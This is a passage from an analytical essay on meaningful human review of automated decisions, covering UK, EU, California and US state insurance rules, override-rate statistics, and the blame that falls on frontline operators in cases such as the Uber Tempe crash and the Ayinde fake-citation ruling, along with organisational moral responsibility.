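- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
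- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria in each person's case, so checking a sample is not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. The organisation should record how the reviewer took part and must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, because a profile can be hard for a reviewer to challenge.

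The nurse meets most of these criteria but fails the last, because she seldom opens the relevant record. Her hourly target and her appraisal are the reasons she fails, but the list doesn't include them. An organisation could satisfy the wording about authority and training without changing the target or the appraisal.

*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) was still a draft at the time of writing, though the ICO closed its consultation on it on 29 May. According to the draft, it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

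### California's narrower rule

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) at first proposed a test closer to the SCHUFA ruling, which would have covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. The business lobby group CalChamber (2025) objected that the right to opt out should apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement.

The CPPA narrowed the rule in May 2025. It now covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. "Substantially" replacing it means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its published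 replies to comments, the agency rejected a complaint that even this definition was too broad.

If a bank officer analysed a credit score and the rest of an application but nearly always followed the score, California's rule would probably not apply. In the EU, the same score could count as the decision. The CPPA's board approved the California rules on 24 July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025) gave 1 January 2026 as their expected starting date. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use.

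### Clinicians and insurance refusals

Many American states have gone further for health insurance by forbidding software to refuse care alone, rather than giving insurers extra duties when software decides alone. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a trade overview, reports that seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026 and that more than a dozen have such rules in total. The table gives the central requirement in seven states. The Nebraska entry follows the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and the Texas entry follows a summary by the American Medical Association.

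| State | Requirement for refusals | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | AI output may not be the sole basis for judging medical necessity | In force |
| Texas | An automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" | In force |
| Washington | Only a licensed physician or health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary | In force since 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for refusing | In force since 1 July 2026 |
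| Colorado | A competent licensed professional must review and approve the refusal | From 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | A licensed provider must review and approve the refusal | From 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | The refusal must rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgement | From 1 January 2027 |

These differences in wording affect whether a brief human review is enough. Under a "sole basis" rule, an insurer could argue that the three minutes its nurse spent on the summary provided a second basis for the refusal. Texas's "wholly or partly" rule is harder to satisfy, although regulators and courts would have to decide whether recommending a refusal counts as partly making it. An insurer would find it difficult to claim that a nurse who saw the model's answer first had exercised the "independent" judgement Utah requires.

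The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) regulates the software more closely than the human review. Insurers must ensure that the AI system bases its determination on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, where applicable, and not only on group data. The professional who approves a refusal must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues, and the statute also requires a review of the plan's coverage terms for the treatment. But it sets no minimum review time and does not explicitly require the professional to open the patient's medical record. Insurers must also tell regulators how human oversight works, including the reviewers' qualifications. The statute does not list workload as part of this disclosure, though a regulator could use the disclosure to ask about it.

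State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans at issue in the UnitedHealth case. RISE Health notes that federal rules already require a clinician to review refusals under these plans.

### What override rates, times and reasons can prove

An organisation that has to show real review will usually start with the override rate, because its software already records it. As before, the system makes E errors in N cases, and the reviewer has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

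overrides = Ed + (N − E)f

Many combinations of E, d and f give the same total. Each row below describes 1,000 cases with an override rate of 2 per cent.

| Reviewer | System's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error of a system that is wrong 2% of the time | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches a fifth of the errors of a system that is wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
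| Catches nothing and overturns 20 correct outputs | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Independent doctors could tell these reviewers apart by re-reading all 20 overrides and a random 50 of the 980 accepted outputs. Re-reading the overrides would identify the reviewer in the last row. If 80 of the accepted outputs were wrong, as in the middle row, there would be only a little over a 1 per cent chance that the sample of 50 included none of them. At 15 minutes a case, the check would take 17.5 hours. Without such a check, even a very low override rate is hard to interpret. The Polish job centres' rate of 0.58 per cent meant little until counsellors explained why they seldom disagreed with the algorithm.

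Time per case has a similar weakness. An average of three minutes over 100 cases could come from a nurse who reads only the summary every time, one who closes 80 simple cases in a minute each and spends 11 minutes on each of the 20 hard ones, or one who leaves every case open for three minutes while she answers the telephone. Time per case is much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds alleged against Cigna, but a file that stayed open for 15 minutes may also have gone unread. The employer would learn more by recording each case's time separately, along with the documents the nurse opened before she decided.

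Written reasons can show what a reviewer noticed, if she wrote them herself. "Records reviewed, patient can recover safely at home" would fit thousands of patients, and software can attach it to all of their files. If the case summary she was given omits a physiotherapist's note, a refusal that mentions the note and explains why home care would still be safe is better evidence that she read the records. Even then, she may have decided first and looked for a justification afterwards.

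All three kinds of evidence come from cases where nobody knows the right answer. Planting cases with known errors in the nurse's queue comes closer to testing the legal question, which is whether she would have decided differently if the evidence had been different.

### A careful reviewer who always agrees

Suppose the nurse reads 200 full records and agrees with the model every time. If the model was right every time, she has done her job properly without correcting anything. She can still meet the four conditions, which concern what she is able and willing to do, as well as the ICO's draft criteria.

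Older guidance could count against her if a regulator applied it mechanically. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises British and EU advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. That advice is sensible if "routinely" means without thinking, but counting how often she agreed with the system cannot show whether she thought about each case. The SCHUFA ruling raises a similar problem because the German court inferred the score's importance partly from how often refusals followed it. The insurer could address this by having her decide some cases before seeing the model's output. If she reached the same results, her agreement would not depend on the model.

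A reviewer who agrees with the model in every case may be missing errors. If earlier tests had shown that the model was wrong 2 per cent of the time, the insurer should expect about four errors in her 200 cases. The chance of there being none would be under 2 per cent, so the insurer would have good reason to re-read some of her cases.

### A panel that sees only what the system selected

An employer's software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a panel carefully discusses the top 50. The panel's choice among those 50 is a human decision, but the other 950 were rejected without anyone making a decision about them.

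The ICO says in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on hiring tools, that most employers believed their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers often did not review low scorers. In one case study, a manager concentrated on candidates marked green and glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

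The ICO's draft conflicts with a suggestion by Sterz and colleagues. They propose that a tool could pick out applicants whom the software had obviously assessed fairly, so that the reviewer would have fewer cases and more time for each. Under the draft, if the software rejected an applicant and the tool judged that assessment fair, the rejection would have had no meaningful human involvement.

Selection does less harm when every person who stands to lose gets a review. Minnesota's insurance law requires a physician to review and decide every case in which the review organisation has concluded that a refusal for clinical reasons is appropriate. The weakness is that the physician receives each case after a person or system has already concluded that it should be refused. The insurer could reduce the influence of that conclusion by hiding it from the physician and mixing in requests that it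 intends to approve.

### A review that comes after the harm

The ICO's draft also requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In one of its examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated, even if an employee later reviews them as a safeguard against bad decisions.

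The value of a late review depends on whether it can undo the harm. If the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test that a patient has already had, it can pay the bill later. If it reverses its refusal to pay for the stroke patient's rehabilitation two weeks after he has fallen at home, it can fund the rehabilitation but cannot undo the injury.

Sometimes an organisation has good reason to act before anyone reviews the case. A bank that suspects fraud, for example, may need to freeze an account within seconds. It would do better to treat the freeze as an automated decision and have someone review it within hours than to describe that later review as human involvement in the freeze.

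### Paperwork or full automation

Businesses object that strict tests are costly and may not improve decisions. CalChamber complained of "unnecessary and unreasonable burdens" in California's draft rule. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect that even under the final rule, reviews will probably fall to relatively senior staff, because reviewers need authority to change decisions. An employer facing that cost might keep the same hurried review and document it better, or it might remove the reviewer and accept the duties that come with automation.

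Employers can save time by automating rejections and reviewing only those that applicants contest. An employer that spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 applications would need 250 hours. If software rejected 950 applicants, 5 per cent of them contested the result, and each challenge took half an hour, the employer would need only about 24 hours. Many employers may already automate rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely.

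The ICO accepts that an employer may either give every candidate meaningful human review or fully automate the decision and apply the legal safeguards. These include telling candidates about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Full automation with these safeguards may be better for a rejected applicant than nominal review, because she can ask for a person to look at her application. If the employer instead claims that a manager decided, she may never learn that software did, and may not get the safeguards.

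That reply is weaker where people are too ill to contest a decision or cannot wait for the result. British law partly addresses this by restricting automated decisions that rely on health data and other sensitive information. Some American states require a clinician to approve refusals, so refusals there cannot be fully automated.

The worry about paperwork is more convincing, because most of these tests concern a reviewer's authority, qualifications and records, which an organisation can document without improving its decisions. Regulators could instead ask what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers caught and how many sound outputs they overturned. Colorado will require insurers to review their AI systems' performance periodically, but its statute contains no duty to test the clinicians who approve refusals.

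## Blame that falls on the last person in the process

When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the nurse who signed it is the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology and often of the people who designed or managed it.

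### Where the idea comes from

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected without reliable readings. The flight computer also stopped blocking moves that could stall the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The controls gave no physical feedback, so when one pilot pushed and another pulled, neither could feel the other's input. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

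French investigators described a combination of causes, including the cockpit's feedback, the crew's training and their responses. American headlines focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. Elish also points out that American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it the computer controls. Certifiers treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

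Elish argues that people blamed the Air France pilots and the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant out of proportion to the control they had, which can happen without anyone planning it. She does not claim that they were blameless. She says the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and that the plant operators' actions undoubtedly made the 1979 partial meltdown worse, although the control room had no direct display of the water level they misjudged. She is writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

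A few chosen accidents can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it before the accidents became widely known. Operators probably face more blame when the news breaks before anyone has examined the system.

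### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. It found that Vasquez had streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and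 prevent the crash. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the history of her movements each time it switched. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. To limit false alarms, Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, and then not to brake hard at all if that could no longer prevent the crash, relying instead on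 the driver.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the braking prevented the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then removed the second person and gave their note-taking to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. They usually checked only after someone reported a problem, so other drivers probably broke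 the ban too. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Days before the crash, the head of its self-driving truck operations warned senior managers that the cars were "routinely in accidents", according to a leaked email described by Fortune (2018). Uber did train drivers on the phone ban, and Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in the company's garage that warned against looking at a phone.

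The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or legal liability, though readers can easily mistake "probable cause" for a finding of fault.

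Visual Expert, a commentator's website, argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis, which stressed how badly people supervise automation. The criticism has some merit, because the NTSB compared Vasquez with an attentive driver while also calling prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same loop 73 times, and almost anyone's mind would have wandered. But choosing to stream a show is different from losing concentration, even if Uber could have predicted both.

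### What prosecutors did

The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) explained in a letter that the case had come from another county because the local prosecutor's office there had previously worked with Uber. The Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (WAMC, 2019) and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it thought the evidence against Uber was weak or that the law on corporate crime made a prosecution difficult.

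Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which can be true even if her lawyer was right.

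Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept. She had real control over whether she watched the road, and she looked away. But only she faced criminal charges, even though Uber controlled the software, the staffing and the cameras. Arizona's governor did suspend Uber's testing in the state. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

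### Invented cases in the High Court

Lawyers who put false citations before a court usually have much more control than a safety driver has over a car's software. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a ruling on two English cases, treated them accordingly. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five judgments that did not exist on behalf of a homeless man who needed housing. She denied using AI tools for her research, and the court did not establish where the citations came from. It concluded that either she had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and that both would be contempt of court.

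In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done partly with AI. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision carried the name of the judge dealing with the application.

The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else who has, must check the results against authoritative sources. Forey could have searched the National Archives' website. Even if her chambers (the shared practice where she trained) had no textbooks or subscriptions, that was only marginal mitigation. The court referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators.

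The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings against Forey, partly because she was so junior and partly because a case against her alone could not cover how others had trained and supervised her and assigned her work. She said that nobody had checked her written work during her second six months of training. Her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision, and the court asked the regulator to look into it.

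The High Court of Justice told leaders of the profession, such as heads of chambers and managing partners, to take "practical and effective measures" to make lawyers comply, but did not specify the measures. It said that publishing guidance was not enough and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether leaders had acted. The law centre that had instructed Forey now requires its staff to check every citation a barrister supplies. It is easier to verify that staff have done these checks than that they have read a memo.

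The ruling also cleared Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal whom the documents had made look guilty. When the council complained about the fake cases, the law centre replied with an email from her that called them "cosmetic errors". The first judge to deal with the matter had no way of knowing that she had not written it. Internal emails later showed that Forey had drafted it and that Hussain's supervisor had told her to send it, changing only "I" and "me" to "we". Hussain had repeatedly asked Forey for copies of the cases. The judges found that she was not at fault in any way, but they could see the internal emails only because the client had given up his right to keep them confidential.

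### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge invented crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, as in Tempe, people blamed the machine less.

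*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments with 780 people. Participants read about an AI tool that wrongly gave low priority to a hospital patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the tool, the IT staff who designed it, a nurse and the hospital's board. They blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or only had the power to step in.

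The second experiment varied whether the tool responded to the considerations staff would think morally decisive, and whether anyone understood its limits. When these conditions were missing, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse any less. The conditions accounted for only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and the board. Whether the nurse was blamed unfairly depends on what she could have noticed, but a reviewer cannot count on the public to excuse her once it learns that her employer set the system up badly.

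Reviewers may judge themselves differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Something went wrong in each of ten flights, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, but for some groups an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one. In the last flight, every action led to a crash.

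People who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who could choose from two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ from those of the other groups. The researchers did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, so some participants might have held it responsible instead.

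People with only one action chose faster and more accurately in the first nine flights, when the AI system always left the right action available. An employer may therefore have to choose between a safer process and a reviewer who feels responsible for it. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, such as a useless second option, which an employer might be tempted to add because two options were enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Their participants were not experts and harmed nobody, so professionals may react differently.

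### Does the concept excuse careless people?

Investigators can trace almost any accident to someone higher up who could have spent more on safety. That alone doesn't clear the person at the controls. If it did, almost no employee would ever be at fault, and Vasquez would have done nothing wrong by watching television. Blame can also be useful. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

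Operators can still be held responsible for their own choices under Elish's concept, because it applies only where blame exceeds control. Uber's failures are a reason to blame Uber as well, and perhaps to punish Vasquez less, but she still chose to stream a show. The term can excuse too much when people apply it before they know what the operator could have done. Saying that management could have done more is too vague to reduce anyone's blame. A more informative criticism is that Uber knew its drivers used phones, had cameras that could catch them, and removed the colleague who might have objected.

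Blaming only the operator also has a practical drawback. If Uber had replaced Vasquez and changed nothing else, the next driver would have sat alone in the same car, with the same braking software and the same unwatched camera.

### Telling a scapegoat from someone rightly blamed

Investigators first need to establish what the last person in the process could have done with the time, information and authority she had. They can then ask whether a competent colleague in her place would probably have failed too, which safety specialists call the substitution test. They also need to know what the people above her knew and could have changed.

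| Person | What she could have done | Would a careful colleague have failed too? | What others knew or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's nurse | Read one full record in fifteen | Almost certainly | The insurer set the pace and chose the summary |
| The paralegal in *Ayinde* | Ask for the cases, which she did | Probably | Her supervisor approved the email |
| The safety driver in Tempe | Watch the road | Many would have lost concentration, but fewer would have streamed a show | Uber knew that drivers used phones and cut the crew to one |
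| The barrister in *Ayinde* | Look up five cases on a free website | No | Her supervision is in dispute |

The nurse and the paralegal would be scapegoats if they were blamed. The barrister deserves blame whatever the regulator finds about her chambers, and the safety driver deserves only part of the blame.

An organisation can often test whether the job or the person was at fault. Uber could have watched a random sample of its videos to see how many drivers looked down for long periods. The job was probably at fault if most did, and the individual drivers if only a few did. But a whole workforce can do something that each member knows is wrong, so investigators should also ask whether the person chose to break a rule or merely failed to keep up an unrealistic standard, and whether managers enforced the rule before the accident. Uber dismissed drivers for using phones, so it did enforce its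 ban, but it seldom looked for offenders.

A worker's defence may also depend on records that her employer holds. Hussain needed internal emails to show that she had followed instructions, and a reviewer whose employer keeps no such records may have only her word. Records of the nurse's screen, her queue and any objections she had raised could clear her, or count against her if they showed that she had opened the physiotherapist's note.

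## Is the organisation morally responsible for the conditions it sets?

Investigators may find that no competent nurse would have caught an error in the time available. That clears the nurse who missed it, but it does not by itself make her employer responsible, because some harms are nobody's fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias holds that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, so society bears the cost. Anyone who blames an organisation for its reviewers' errors has to explain how those errors differ from the loss of the Mars vehicle.

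### Four pairs of cases

In these invented cases, software reads chest scans and a doctor confirms or corrects each reading. In each case, the doctor misses a patient's small tumour.

| Case | What happens | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| The fast day | A doctor has 200 scans to check in eight hours, or 2.4 minutes each | The same doctor makes the same mistake on a day with 20 scans, or 24 minutes each |
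| The refused request | A doctor with 200 scans a day had asked in writing for fewer, and her head of department refused | A colleague with the same workload never complained |
| The careless doctor | A doctor with 20 scans, full records and no penalty for disagreeing watches football on her phone | A doctor in the same conditions looks carefully and still misses the tumour |
| The default setting | A clinic with three doctors keeps the developer's default, which hides findings that the software scores below 30 out of 100 | A large hospital chooses the same setting after its own tests show that it hides early tumours |

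### An argument in five steps

The case for blaming the organisation runs as follows.

1. Blame for an error requires control and knowledge.
2. The organisation controls pace, reviewability and incentives.
3. These predictably change how many errors get through.
4. Whoever knowingly sets conditions that predictably produce errors, when better ones were feasible, is responsible for those errors.
5. So the organisation is responsible for them, even where a reviewer is too.

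The University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020) illustrates the first premise with the example of a doctor in intensive care. If she decides on her own to give a patient with sepsis more fluids, she controls the decision and understands the patient's condition. If software interprets the data and recommends the fluids, she has less control and may not know the reasons for the recommendation.

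Head office can have the relevant control and knowledge before the nurse clicks, although the first premise, taken strictly, would excuse it because it has no control at the moment she does. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, applies similar reasoning to delegating a task to a machine, and traces responsibility both to the person who hands over the task at the time and to those who designed and approved the system for it, even if none of them foresaw the particular harm. Whether they also deserve blame depends partly on whether the purpose justified the risk.

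To blame a particular organisation for the pace it sets, someone still has to show that it knew, or should have known, what effects its conditions would have, and that it had a better option.

### Can an organisation know or control anything?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, partly because a group's decision can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three managers at the insurer agree to keep the target of fifteen cases an hour only if the model is accurate and the nurses have time to catch its mistakes. They vote on each condition separately. The first manager believes both, the second believes only that the model is accurate, and the third believes only that the nurses have time. Each condition wins by two votes to one, so the insurer keeps the target, although two of the three managers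 think it shouldn't.

If only individuals can deserve blame, the total blame may be less than the harm warrants. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, uses Pettit's description of this shortfall as "a deficit" in the moral accounting books.

Critics reply that only people form intentions and act on them, a view the philosopher Manuel Velasquez defended in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983). Anyone who blames a company even though it has no mind of its own also needs a reason not to blame software. Porter and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an institution's moral agency as the combined agency of its members.

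The five-step argument can hold whether or not organisations are agents. If they are not, "the organisation" can refer to the people in it who had authority over pace, reviewability and incentives. This reading may leave blame unassigned in cases like the managers' vote. But the two managers who opposed the target could see what their voting rule had produced and could have objected, so less blame may go unassigned than it first appears.

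It is harder to establish who knows about the conditions than who has authority over them. The nurse knows that she cannot read the records, the appeals department could find out how many refusals patients overturn, and the board sees only the cost per case. Thompson (2017) offers a workable standard in *Designing Responsibility*. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular employee's mistake still has no excuse if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish quickly. By this standard, a board that never asks about appeals is not excused because nobody told it about them.

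### Many hands

Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) explains that because many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decision, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively, and preferred to judge each official by what she caused and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

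In his later essay, Thompson keeps that approach but admits its limits. Even after investigators give each person a fair share of blame, the shares may look small beside the harm. But blaming only the organisation either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.

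His own solution is to hold people responsible for the design of the organisation as well as for single outcomes. People are answerable for the harm a structure causes if they knew about the harm and could have changed the structure but did not. In future, he would appoint overseers to find and correct such defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the overseers fail. They should be independent and well informed. He concedes that these aims conflict, since overseers learn most from insiders and may come to depend on them.

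Under this approach, someone must answer separately for the insurer's hourly target and appraisal formula. In the case of the refused request, that person is the head of department, because he had the information and the authority to grant it.

### From an average to one patient

Experiments and real cases support the third premise, although the size of the effect varies. But an average effect is not enough to establish why a particular doctor missed a tumour.

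Suppose doctors make 10 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 scans at a slow pace and 40 at a fast pace. If every error made at the slow pace would also be made at the fast pace, the faster pace causes 30 of the 40 errors. When a doctor misses a patient's tumour on a fast day, there is then a 75 per cent chance that the doctor would have found it with more time. If the fast pace raised the number of errors only from 10 to 15, that chance would be one in three, and the doctor would probably have missed the tumour anyway.

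The hospital was choosing between 10 errors and 40, and it can be responsible for the extra 30 even if nobody can ever say which patients they affected. Thompson likewise counts a continuing practice among the outcomes for which officials can be responsible. Matthias doubts that we can use statistics to answer questions about responsibility. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against an error by any one machine. This is a fair objection to predicting which lift will fail, but the hospital only had to compare the total number of errors.

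Each patient on the fast day also has the complaint that the hospital exposed him to a needless risk, whatever caused his misdiagnosis. This is a weaker complaint than that the hospital caused his injury, and courts, which usually decide one claimant's case at a time, may give it less weight.

As the remaining 10 errors show, careful doctors miss some tumours even with 24 minutes per scan, so an error on the slow day is not simply the doctor's fault. The careful colleague in the third pair may be one of these doctors, and her error may be nobody's fault, like the loss of the Mars vehicle.

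### Which errors count

The fourth premise is too broad. Every hospital knows that some errors will get through whatever it does. If a hospital could have avoided only 30 of 40 errors, it is to blame for at most those 30. It may not be to blame even for those if it had a good reason for the faster pace. During an epidemic, for example, one doctor might check 200 scans because otherwise 180 patients would get no check.

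"Feasible" also needs a limit, because more time always costs money. The slow pace adds 21.6 minutes per scan, or 360 hours per 1,000 scans. If a doctor's hour costs $150, the hospital pays $54,000 to prevent 30 errors, or $1,800 per error. A hospital will struggle to justify refusing to spend that much to avoid a missed cancer. If the extra time prevented only one error in 10,000 scans, the cost would be $540,000 per error, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere in the hospital.

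A better version of the premise is that an organisation is to blame for the extra errors its conditions produce compared with a feasible alternative, if it knew or should have known about those errors and had no good enough reason to accept them.

### The doctor between the hospital and the patient

Defenders of the hospital can reply that the doctor, a trained adult, signed the report. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that another person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm. If a doctor saw the tumour and omitted it from her report out of spite, the number of scans on her list would be irrelevant.

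A doctor who misses a tumour in a rushed reading has not chosen to miss it. The pace is dangerous because it leads to such mistakes, so her mistake can hardly break the connection between the pace and the harm. Incentives are a harder case, because a nurse who protects her appraisal by confirming a refusal she believes is wrong acts deliberately. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a relevant example from philosophy, in which a captain orders Jim to select one prisoner for execution and will have all the prisoners shot if he refuses. The paper cites Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created Jim's dilemma. The nurse has more freedom than Jim, because she could object or resign, so she keeps more of the blame than he does, but the insurer still created the conflict between her pay and her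 patient's interests.

Professionals also have a duty to refuse unsafe work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that before a flight, a pilot must check whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If he neglects this and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for failing to check. The doctor with 200 scans is in a similar position. She knew at nine in the morning how long the list was, so she may be responsible even if she has no good options by four in the afternoon.

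The two doctors in the second pair differ in how far they met this duty. The one who asked for fewer scans did at least part of what it requires, and after her letter the hospital cannot claim ignorance. She could also have signed only the scans she had examined properly and returned the rest. If the head of department had forbidden that too, she could only have resigned, which would have left the same list for someone else. Her colleague who said nothing has a weaker defence, but the hospital is still partly to blame, because it could work out without her help that the list allowed 2.4 minutes per scan.

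### When competitors do the same

Thompson advises against taking officials literally when they say they had "no choice", because they usually mean that they did not choose the range of options in front of them. A hospital may say it, for example, because its rivals give doctors 200 scans a day and it would go bankrupt if it gave them 20. Aristotle's sea captain in a storm must either throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship, but he still decides which. Thompson adds that regulators may have had to allow oil companies to drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety.

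The hospital isn't limited to a quota of 20 or 200 scans. It could set 100, or give doctors longer for patients with a high risk of cancer. Some improvements cost little money, such as no longer marking doctors down for disagreeing with the software. Even if competition excuses the hospital for not providing 24 minutes per scan, it may not excuse that penalty, which the hospital's rivals never forced it to impose.

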